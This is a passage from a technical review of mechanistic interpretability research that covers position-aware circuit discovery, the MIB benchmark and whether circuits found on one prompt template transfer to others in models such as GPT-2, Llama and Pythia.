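To build a circuit, the algorithm starts with the logits at the final position. It then repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit.

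Haklay and colleagues first tested PEAP on the year-span task in GPT-2 small, where all prompts come from one template and line up exactly. They used 500 prompts to find the circuits and another 500 to test them. The position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than the position-agnostic ones and were about as faithful. Part of this gain follows from the definitions, since a position-agnostic circuit includes an edge at every position even if the edge matters at only one. The smaller circuit is still more informative, because it specifies where each edge matters.

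### Schemas for prompts of different lengths

Haklay and colleagues introduced schemas for prompts that don't line up. A schema divides every prompt in a dataset into the same sequence of labelled spans, each made up of consecutive tokens. In the example above, "war" and "Black Plague" can both be the "subject", and 1453 and 1353 can both be the "start year", even though they are at different positions.

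PEAP first scores the edges between individual tokens in each prompt. The scores of all edges that run from one span to another are then added up and averaged over the dataset:

score(A → B) = (1/N) Σₓ Σ (scores of edges from tokens in A to tokens in B in prompt x)

where A and B are spans and N is the number of prompts. The result is a circuit with one position per span. To test it on a particular prompt, the researchers convert each edge between spans back into all the matching edges between tokens. Because scores add up within a span, effects of +0.4 at "Black" and −0.4 at "Plague" would still cancel out.

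A person can write the schema, but Haklay and colleagues also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, do it. Claude wrote three schemas from five example prompts each, merged them into one and applied it to each prompt separately. A program checked that every token belonged to exactly one span and that the spans were in the right order. If Claude failed to apply the schema to at least a fifth of the examples, it had to write a new one.

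In one version, the researchers also told Claude which tokens most influenced the studied model's output, as estimated from gradients. For the year-span task, this led Claude to write a schema that separated the first two digits of the start year from the last two, as the human schema did, instead of putting the whole year in one span. The split matters because the last two digits determine which answers are valid.

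Haklay and colleagues report that in three runs on one version of IOI, Claude divided 48%, 92% and 89% of the prompts validly. They discarded invalid prompts and accepted a run only if at least 90% were valid, which usually took no more than three attempts. In the accepted runs, Claude's division agreed with a human's on 82% to 100% of spans, depending on the task. Two other models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, did not meet the threshold. All three models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

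The main experiments covered the year-span task in GPT-2 small, IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and a test of gender bias called WinoBias in Llama-3-8B. In a typical WinoBias prompt, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model must name the person "she" refers to. The right answer is "doctor", but Llama-3-8B chose the stereotyped answer, in this case "nurse", on 65% of such prompts. The researchers used only those prompts, to find the components responsible for the stereotyped answers.

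They measured how often the circuit and the full model ranked the same next token first. On every task, position-aware circuits agreed closely with the full model at much smaller sizes than position-agnostic ones did. Schemas that Claude wrote with information about influential tokens did about as well as schemas written by humans. Without that information, the circuits were usually worse, although the choice of schema made little difference for Llama-3-8B on IOI. On WinoBias, small circuits often gave the right answer even though the full model did not, and the stereotyped answer became more common as the circuits grew.

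Later papers also use the method. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), for example, uses it to study models that grade text, a task that requires comparing separate passages.

### What a schema still assumes

A schema allows spans of different lengths, but the same spans must appear in the same order in every prompt. The order matters because attention heads take information only from the current position and earlier ones, so an edge from one span to a later span cannot exist in a prompt where the two spans are swapped.

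Even IOI does not meet this condition. The right answer is the first name in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" but the second in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Haklay and colleagues had to treat these as two datasets with separate schemas, because putting both names in one span would have mixed the signals from the right answer and the wrong one. They also separated the WinoBias prompts by whether the right answer came first or second.

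For some tasks, putting spans in a fixed order is not enough to align two prompts. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) trained a small transformer to count characters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it must answer 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the bar. Inputs range from 7 to 31 characters, and the characters to be counted can be anywhere before the bar.

The model has two layers with one attention head each. In the first layer, the head at the character after the bar attends to earlier copies of that character and collects the count. In the second, the head at the colon copies the count from there and uses it to produce the answer.

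Huang and colleagues could check this account by patching because every input has a colon and a character after the bar, and these two positions have fixed roles. They made the corrupted input by changing one character before the bar, which kept the length the same. Patching the first head at the character after the bar accounted for the whole change in the answer, and then patching the second head at the colon added almost nothing. When they patched in the opposite order, the patch at the colon accounted for the whole change. This is the expected result if the count passes through the first head and then the second.

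The positions before the bar are harder to represent in a circuit. Huang and colleagues see two options. One circuit could cover all inputs by connecting every earlier position to a single node, but the counting would then be hidden inside that node. Or each input could have its own circuit, with connections only from the characters being counted. Finding these circuits one by one would be slow, and researchers would still need to explain how the connections change from input to input.

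Schemas have the same problem. If everything before the bar is one span, the schema again gives a single connection that hides the counting. If each character is its own span, the third span may contain a counted "v" in one input and an uncounted "z" in the next.

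## Why new methods are still tested on templates

Each requirement of a patching experiment may seem modest, but the losses multiply. With invented rates, 1,000 natural prompts might shrink like this:

| Requirement | Share of remaining prompts that meet it | Prompts left |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is one token | 40% | 400 |
| A single edit changes the answer | 50% | 200 |
| The edit keeps the number of tokens the same | 30% | 60 |
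| The model answers correctly | 70% | 42 |

Real losses can be as large; Mo and colleagues kept less than 3% of their sets of drug names. The 42 surviving prompts would also not line up with one another.

With a template, researchers can filter words instead of prompts. In *S^3martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) kept only the names, places and objects that each model's tokenizer encodes as a single token, then combined them in one IOI template. If thirty names, ten places and ten objects pass such a filter, they give 30 × 29 × 10 × 10 = 87,000 sentences, all with the same number of tokens.

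*CircuitKIT* says that circuit discovery has largely been confined to a few standard tasks because pairs are difficult to build. Of the 13 search methods in the toolkit, 11 need pairs. But this can't be the whole explanation, because researchers also use the same tasks to test methods that don't need pairs.

### Checking a method against a known answer

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, replaced the corrupted prompt with noise. Their method changes the output of every attention head to

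λh + (1 − λ)ε

where h is the head's normal output, ε is random noise with the mean and variance of the head's outputs across a batch of prompts, and λ is a learned weight between 0 and 1. Training keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones while letting as little information through as possible. The heads with the highest λ form the circuit. Nothing in this procedure requires a template, but Bian and colleagues tested it on IOI and the year-span task, which they chose so that they could compare it fairly with earlier methods.

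Anyone who proposes a new method has to show that its results are right. This is hard to do with an ordinary sentence, because nobody knows in advance which components produced the prediction. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, researchers can compare a new circuit with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified by hand. Most such reference circuits are for templated tasks.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, which traces a circuit from a single run on one prompt. The paper compares ACC++'s circuits with reference circuits for IOI, the year-span task and a task of choosing a pronoun of the right gender. It also traces two other prompts, including "Fact: capital of the state containing Dallas is", but presents these as illustrations of the method's output.

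Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, used ordinary text for training but not for finding circuits. They further trained GPT-2 and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo on general text until the models used less than 0.5% of their attention connections, with little loss of accuracy. To show that this made circuits smaller, they tested the models on copying a string of letters, IOI, the year-span task and completing Python documentation.

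The same few tasks recur across recent methods:

| Method | Needs pairs? | Tasks used to test its circuits |
|---|---|---|
| ACC++ (Franco and colleagues) | No | IOI, year span, gendered pronouns |
| IBCircuit (Bian and colleagues) | No | IOI, year span |
| S^3martCirc (Zheng and colleagues) | Not in its training objective, but the dataset consists of pairs | IOI, acronyms |
| Sparse attention (Draye and colleagues) | Not for training, but for finding circuits | Copying, IOI, year span, Python documentation |
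| Position-aware edge attribution patching | Yes | IOI, year span, WinoBias |

Reference circuits are not always a reliable standard. In the acronym task, a model reads a phrase such as "The Three Letter Acronym" and supplies the last letter of "TLA". Zheng and colleagues recovered four of the eight heads in the published circuit. For two of those four, their method assigned a single role, while earlier researchers had found that each head could play either of two. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the heads having several functions, not to an error by their method. They may be right, but comparing their results with the published circuit cannot show whether they are.

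Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M a previous token head. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found that on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, this head gave most attention to the previous token only 42% of the time. The paper also tested whether an AI agent could work out the roles of components in six published circuits. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one task, so the agent could have matched them from memory.

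Researchers can also get a known answer by building the circuit into a model. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, assembled 84 partly synthetic circuits with 163 labelled components. These circuits provide a more secure reference, but a method that works on them may still fail on circuits that a language model learns from ordinary text.

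### A shared benchmark

Mueller and colleagues created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, so that researchers could compare methods on the same prompts, models and scores. They chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and two kinds of multiple-choice question because they had not:

- **IOI:** 40,000 sentences from 43 templates, with names that are single tokens in every model tested.
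- **Arithmetic:** about 75,000 additions and subtractions of numbers with up to two digits, in six templates.
- **Colour questions:** 260 generated questions that contain their own answers, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?"
- **ARC:** about 7,500 school science questions from an existing dataset.

Each prompt in the benchmark comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, called corrupted prompts. For example, when scoring IOI circuits, Mueller and colleagues always replace the repeated name with a third name. Fixing the counterfactual matters because, as they point out, it largely defines the task. The benchmark also tests circuits on names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

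The first of MIB's two tracks compares methods for finding circuits. EAP-IG did best on average. Circuits found with corrupted prompts scored better than those found with average activations. On IOI in Gemma-2, for example, the distance between EAP's circuit and the full model was 0.06 with corrupted prompts and 0.25 with average activations, where 0 is perfect. Mueller and colleagues expected this, partly because the test also replaces activations with values from corrupted prompts.

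One part of the benchmark avoids that advantage. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit, then measured how reliably each method ranked the circuit's edges above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. Here EAP did better with averages (0.78) than with corrupted prompts (0.73). Information flow routes, a method that needs no second prompt, tied with standard EAP-IG at 0.71, though it was far behind on the main test. This result comes from only one artificial model, but it suggests that the main test understates how well methods that don't use prompt pairs can find the right components.

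In the second track, methods must find where a model stores a causal variable, an intermediate quantity in a proposed algorithm, such as the carry in two-digit addition. The track uses the same kind of swap that Geiger and colleagues used to check a network against an algorithm. For example, the carry is 1 in 17 + 25 and 0 in 30 + 47, so patching the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

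The best method in this track was distributed alignment search, which uses the proposed algorithm to learn which directions in a model's activations hold each variable. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the model's raw activations. For the carry variable, the best method produced the predicted answer 31% of the time in Gemma-2, which is no better than chance, and 54% of the time in Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have a carry variable. A low score can therefore mean either that the method failed or that the proposed algorithm was wrong.

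ARC extends MIB beyond generated questions, but the algorithm proposed for it in this track describes only how the model retrieves the letter of the correct option. The algorithm starts after the model has determined which option answers the science question.

### The 2025 competition and the meaning of a good score

Four teams entered ten methods in the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition based on MIB. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the best circuit method depended on the metric. One metric is the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better. The team that did best on it averaged the edge scores of four existing methods and reached 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, against 1.85 for EAP-IG. Since the full model has a faithfulness of 1, these circuits favour the right name much more strongly than the model does. A high value therefore shows that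 a circuit's components help with the task, not that the circuit closely resembles the model.

Another team resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples. This method scored 0.02 for distance from the full model on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG. But on colour questions in Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. Several methods are now so close to perfect on IOI that the task is barely useful for comparing them.

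In the second track, one team extended distributed alignment search with nonlinear functions. This raised average accuracy for identifying a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. The organisers warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

A good circuit score on MIB shows that the circuit preserves the model's choice between particular answers on new examples of the same task with the same kind of contrast. Like the score Wang and colleagues used, it does not show that the circuit is complete. Mueller and colleagues could measure completeness only in the model with the built-in circuit. A good score also does not show that the circuit carries out a single mechanism. When Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from two tasks that a model handles differently, existing methods returned one circuit that combined both mechanisms and was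 about as faithful as separate circuits for each task.

A method that leads on one test can also do very badly on another, even on the same task. Zheng and colleagues removed each method's circuit from GPT-2 and measured how far accuracy on IOI fell. Removing the roughly 38 heads and neurons chosen by attribution patching with integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG, lowered accuracy by only 0.2%. Removing a similar number chosen by exact activation patching lowered it by 71%. These results do not contradict MIB's, because MIB scores edges and keeps the circuit instead of removing it.

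### The case for and against simple tasks

Templates let researchers control what differs between prompts and let others repeat an experiment on equivalent data. They also make it easy to prove an explanation wrong. A program can work out the right answer to every IOI sentence, so researchers can test a prediction on thousands of new sentences, as Wang and colleagues did by repeating the other name. If a method can't find a useful circuit even on templates, researchers have little reason to trust it on harder text. Success on templates is weaker evidence about how a method will do on ordinary text, which lacks the features that made the test easy.

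Critics can reply that IOI is an unusual task to study. Few ordinary sentences name two people, repeat one name and stop just before repeating the other. Training therefore puts little pressure on a model to learn this exact task, and the same heads may have different functions on other text, as the supposed previous token head in Pythia does. A researcher interested only in a narrow task could train a small model on that task alone, so that no unrelated computation would overlap with the circuit.

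Studying a rare sentence can still reveal components that a model uses elsewhere, but researchers have to check this for each component. Zheng and colleagues point out that the IOI and acronym circuits both contain previous token heads and heads that move names or letters to the output.

A second objection is that little work of equal detail followed. *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, a personal essay from late 2024, calls IOI the most interesting circuit anyone had found in a language model. The essay argues that if the field were working well, researchers would already have mapped many circuits in seven-billion-parameter models. This was somewhat too harsh even then, because researchers had already described a 64-head circuit in LLaMA-7B that tracks which object is in which box. But that task also uses a template, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural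 Networks* (2026), a review, still finds that most detailed circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks.

Circuit research began with templates and has mostly stayed with them, despite some attempts to move further, such as the inclusion of ARC in MIB. There is no record of an earlier period when researchers explained ordinary text in similar detail. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which evaluates interpretability research, combines replications of IOI and other familiar circuits with open-ended questions about topics such as sarcasm.

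So far, few researchers have taken up the harder tasks. The shared task reports results for five submitted circuit methods, all of which have scores on IOI but only one of which has a score on ARC. Part of the reason may be that ARC takes much more computation to study, because it requires a larger model. GPT-2 small can do IOI but answers only 3% of ARC questions correctly.

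## Whether a circuit found on one template explains another

Researchers usually test a circuit on new prompts from the templates they used to find it. A high score on this test does not show whether the circuit also explains how the model does the same task when the sentence has a different structure. To find out, researchers measure transfer, which is how faithful a circuit found on one set of prompts remains on another.

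The score needs a standard of comparison, because a small circuit can capture a model's behaviour more easily on some prompts than on others. Rai and colleagues compare the transferred circuit with one of the same size found on the new prompts themselves:

shortfall(A → B) = f(C_B, B) − f(C_A, B)

Here C_A and C_B are the circuits found on prompt sets A and B, and f(C, B) is the faithfulness of circuit C on the prompts in B. For example, Rai and colleagues found one circuit in GPT-2 small on ordinary IOI sentences and another on sentences that replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". On the sentences with replaced names, the second circuit had a faithfulness of 0.83 and the first had 0.56, a difference of 0.27.

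Some shortfall will arise by chance, because each test uses only 200 prompts. To estimate how much, Rai and colleagues drew two random samples from the same test prompts, with repeats allowed, and compared the faithfulness of one circuit on both. They did this 2,000 times and set the noise level at the 95th percentile of the differences. A transfer fails if its shortfall exceeds the larger of the two sets' noise levels, which was 0.04 in this example. The rule accounts for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit.

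A simpler comparison uses the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 50 in common, score 50/150, or 0.33. For circuits that contain 5% of a model's edges, Rai and colleagues give an index of 0.026 for two random selections and 0.58 for circuits found on two halves of the same data. The index doesn't measure whether either circuit works on the other's prompts.

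### Scores that are too high

A transferred circuit can also be unfaithful by outperforming the model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the IOI circuit on sentences that repeat both names. Wang and colleagues had used such sentences to confuse the full model but had not tested the circuit on them. Nainani and colleagues inserted "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to", and in a second variant added another sentence about Mary.

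| IOI prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The extra mentions of Mary made the full model less certain but had little effect on the circuit. Nainani and colleagues traced the difference to the test, which replaces every path outside the circuit with an average. In the original circuit, the duplicate token and induction heads act only at the second "John". The test therefore removed the signal that "Mary" had also occurred before, so the S-inhibition heads could only steer attention away from "John", which happens to give the right answer. In the full model, one S-inhibition head divides its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

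Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the two variants and found all the original heads again. Edge overlap with the original circuit was 92% and 85%, and the new edges came from the added words. The model therefore seems to use the same heads on these sentences, but the original circuit lacks some of the inputs to those heads.

Scores can also be too high when the full model has only a weak preference, because the denominator of the faithfulness ratio is then small. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the most extreme scores on single prompts usually had this cause. They recommend summing the effects over all prompts before dividing. As an invented example, suppose the model's effect is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.6 and 0.6. The two ratios are 0.9 and 6.0, which average 3.45, but the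 ratio of the totals is 4.2 / 4.1, or 1.02.

### How often circuits transfer

Rai and colleagues ran the largest test so far. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks and compared variants that differ in one respect, such as word order, the number of items or the kind of label. For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out tasks that a model could not do reliably.

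The tasks include IOI, addition, sequence completion and entity binding. In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated list of names. In entity binding, it reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and completes "Box D contains the".

| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | Transfer neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
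| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer both ways. But about three quarters of all pairs come from entity binding, so this fraction mostly reflects that task. A small failure also counts the same as a large one. On addition, where the noise is low, no shortfall was larger than about 0.03.

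The largest failures are on entity binding. In one set of variants, every prompt lists eight items and only the position of the item in question changes. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Position of the item | Circuit found on position 1 | Circuit found on position 8 | Circuit found on the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
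| 4 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The circuit for the first item scores 0.27 on questions about the last item, while the last item's own circuit scores 0.93 on them. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results list 0.80.) Most of the drop comes at the last position, just before the question. The circuit for the last item works fairly well at every position.

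Rai and colleagues suggest that one-way transfer means either that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. But it could also mean that the search found a better circuit on one variant. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuit found on sentences that mention the repeated name before the other name scored 0.89 on sentences with added filler and 0.85 on passive sentences. The circuits found on those sentences scored only 0.56 and 0.52. One-way transfer is therefore weak evidence that a model uses different mechanisms.

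The rule also has no upper limit on scores. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on lists of eight items scored 1.98 on lists of two, which counts as a successful transfer even though the circuit's preference is far stronger than the model's.

Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that don't transfer in either direction as their best evidence of different mechanisms. Two of these pairs, both from entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B, are doubtful. The circuit for the last item was counted as failing on the third because it scored 0.96, compared with 1.08 for the third item's own circuit, but 0.96 is closer to the full model's score of 1. On the fourth item, it fell short by 0.06, barely above the noise level of 0.05.

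The result for names and letters in IOI is stronger. Neither circuit transferred to the other's prompts in any of the three models, with shortfalls of 0.08 to 0.27. However, the letter variant changes more than the vocabulary. It calls both people "Person" and ends the prompt with that word, so the model has to predict a letter instead of a name.

Edge overlap would not have predicted most of these outcomes. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

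### When one circuit combines two mechanisms

Researchers often average edge scores over several templates. If the model uses different mechanisms for some of them, the resulting circuit may contain parts of several mechanisms and still score well, as happened when Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed tasks.

Rai and colleagues searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B on two tasks, addition and entity binding. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. They then searched on an equal mix of the two tasks and found a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

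An uneven mixture can have the same effect. In GPT-2 small, once IOI made up 30% of a dataset that otherwise consisted of sequence completion, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a dedicated IOI circuit. With plain EAP, mixing had this effect for only seven of nine pairs of tasks. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose Data-driven Circuit Discovery, which sorts the prompts into groups before averaging, then finds a circuit for each group with an existing method. In the version they tested, they scored every edge on each prompt separately and marked the smallest set of edges that made up 99% of the prompt's total score. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar sets of marked edges.

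This clustering separated different tasks perfectly. Within a task, it worked best on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had not transferred in either direction. There, at least 87% of the prompts landed in a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. But the circuits found on these groups clearly covered different variants in only four of the seven cases, and random groups produced the same division in two. On the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues had also told the algorithm how many variants to expect, because it otherwise created too many groups. A researcher who doesn't know the variants in advance could still use the groups to decide which prompts to compare, and then test whether circuits transfer between them.

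### Conflicting results on subject–verb agreement

Wu and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a task in which the model must choose a singular or plural verb. They first tried to make the search itself less erratic. EAP-IG gives equal weight to every gradient on the path from the corrupted to the clean input. Their method, CEAP, instead weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step:

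score = Σₖ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

where aₖ is the activation at step k and gₖ the gradient there. If an activation changes mostly in the first few steps, the gradients at those steps count most. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on new samples from the same template, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

They then found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, drawn from templates covering 15 sentence frames. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits from the same group and almost none between circuits from different groups. Circuits for IOI also varied with the template, as Franco and colleagues had found by tracing prompts one at a time.

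Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in countless ways. A researcher who alters a known circuit to change a model's behaviour could then get unexpected results on an unfamiliar phrasing. In their example, a circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" gave the wrong verb form a higher probability than the right one after "The teachers the parent". This may be because the verb agrees with the first noun in the first sentence and with the second noun in the other. A circuit found on the second type of sentence still gave the right form a higher probability on the first type, with a difference of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the full model.

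The argument depends on how fast the number of circuits grows as researchers add templates. Fifteen templates fell into only two groups, so a few circuits might cover most phrasings. Low overlap between circuits also does not establish that their mechanisms differ, since different components may carry out the same computation.

Wu and colleagues tested whether training code-writing models to have very few nonzero weights makes them use one circuit for every template. As the models became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The models may just have been reusing the same parts for unrelated purposes.

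*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) identifies an agreement circuit in Pythia-1B that transfers much better. It consists of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and respond strongly to plural nouns. The head carries the information to the end of the prompt, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the logits of singular and plural verbs.

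Yao and colleagues found the circuit on sentences such as "The guard near the doctors", in which a second noun separates the subject from its verb. To test it, they replaced its activations with those from the same sentence with a subject of the opposite number. They then measured how far the model's preference moved:

sufficiency = (G_original − G_patched) / (G_original − G_opposite)

G is the log probability of the verb form that fits the original sentence minus that of the other form. It is measured on the original sentence, on the same sentence after the patch, and on the sentence with the opposite subject. A score of 100% means patching the circuit has the same effect on G as changing the subject.

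| Start of the sentence | Sufficiency |
|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 83% |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 80% |
| The guard | 78% |
| At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
| The guard near the respected senior doctors | 88% |
| 80 sentence openings from Wikipedia | 82% |
| The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

The circuit also worked with new subjects (82%) and new verbs (85%). The clear exception was sentences with an adverb, where the patch reduced the model's preference for the original verb form from 3.70 to 0.56, when a complete reversal would have taken it to −3.87. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the end of the circuit may work only directly after a noun phrase. The full model still chose the right form after an adverb, so components outside the circuit must also be able to produce it.

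The Wikipedia result is encouraging, but most of those openings closely resemble the original template, such as "The walls of the nave" and "The cost of construction". The study also used only single-token subjects and handwritten opposite versions.

The studies by Wu and colleagues and by Yao and colleagues do not directly contradict each other. They used different models, and Wu and colleagues measured overlap while Yao and colleagues measured the effect of a patch. The patching test is less strict than a faithfulness test, because components outside the circuit can still react to the patch. The verb agrees with the first noun in all of Yao and colleagues' templates, but with a later noun in some of Wu and colleagues' templates.

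### Which changes a circuit survives

Rewording a prompt's instructions seems to have little effect on which circuit is found. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* examines models that rate text from 1 to 5, for example for grammar or for similarity to another sentence. When the researchers paraphrased the instructions and searched for circuits again, the new circuits overlapped with the old ones about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data did. Only renaming the labels of the prompt's fields reduced the overlap noticeably. However, this test measured only overlap, and the paraphrases did not change the text being graded or the rating scale.

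Changing the form of the answer had a larger effect. For grammar judgements in Gemma-3-12B, the researchers compared the circuit for ratings with the one for yes-or-no answers. Of the 17 attention heads they analysed, three were in both circuits, nine only in the rating circuit and five only in the yes-or-no circuit. The shared components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and the specialised ones near the output.

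Across these studies, circuits tend to survive changes to the words around the information they use, such as a paraphrased instruction, an opening phrase, extra adjectives or a different way of asking for a sum. They more often fail when the change affects where the relevant information is among competing items, what kind of token the model must produce, or which word comes just before the answer, as with the last item in a list, the letters in IOI and the adverb. Sequence completion is consistent with this, because its variants change how much of a pattern the model has to match but still require it to copy the name that followed the pattern earlier.

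A change in absolute position doesn't seem to be the problem, because the agreement circuit still worked when "At the office" moved every later word to the right.

This pattern is tentative, because no study has varied these factors separately across several tasks. Some failures may also be due to difficulty. GPT-2 small gets about 99% of ordinary IOI sentences right but only 61% of those with three people, so a circuit may do badly there because the model does. Difficulty cannot explain the failures in Llama-3.1-8B, where only one pair out of seven transferred both ways even though the model answered every IOI variant perfectly.

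Transfer also depends on the model. On nearly the same set of entity-binding pairs, circuits transferred both ways for 19 of 51 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and for 9 of 50 in Qwen2.5-7B.

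## When different circuits carry out the same computation

A comparison of circuits found on two sets of prompts can support three different claims:

1. The circuits share few edges.
2. At least one of the circuits fails on the other's prompts.
3. The model computes its answer differently on the two sets.

Researchers usually want to know about the third, but overlap scores bear only on the first and transfer scores only on the second.

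*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. If a researcher sets B to 0, the output is still correct for both inputs, and the same is true if the researcher sets A to 0 instead. The circuit through A and the circuit through B therefore produce the same outputs, although they share no internal units.

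A search that removes one unit at a time would return only one of these circuits. It can remove A without any effect, because B still supplies the answer, but then it has to keep B. If a slight difference between two datasets changes the order of removal, the search returns B for one dataset and A for the other.

The circuit with only A and the circuit with only B each have one unit, so choosing the smallest circuit can't decide between them. A researcher can test them further by changing one unit directly. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both units predicts the result of every such change.

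The second claim doesn't establish the third either, because a search may have missed edges that the circuit needs on the new prompts. A shared component also doesn't guarantee a shared computation. Makou and colleagues cite a finding by Franco and colleagues that the same IOI head can carry different internal signals on different templates.

### Rare and common words in a copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou et al.) keeps the task and the sentence frame fixed and varies only how common the words are. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again. The model must produce the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with other random ones.

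They drew the words from four frequency bands, matched for word length, and from a control set that mixed the bands in proportion to each word's frequency in the training data. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions, with new words each time, in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

| Model | Edge overlap, same band | Edge overlap, different bands | Circuit accuracy, own condition | Circuit accuracy, other conditions |
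|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The circuits for rare and common words differ in structure, yet they work almost as well on other frequency bands as on their own. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, a difference in structure without a corresponding difference in what the circuits compute. In every model, the overlap between circuits (the Jaccard index) is lower between bands than within them, by a small but statistically reliable amount. The share of a circuit's edges that appear in all five conditions falls from 74% in the smallest model to 27% in the largest.

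The averages hide an asymmetry in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits found on more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the smaller ones, so the smaller circuits may just lack some edges needed for harder prompts.

In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. The edges that appeared in all five recovered only 67% in Pythia-160M and 14% in Pythia-1.4B. One would expect this if the model has several usable routes and each search keeps a different selection of them.

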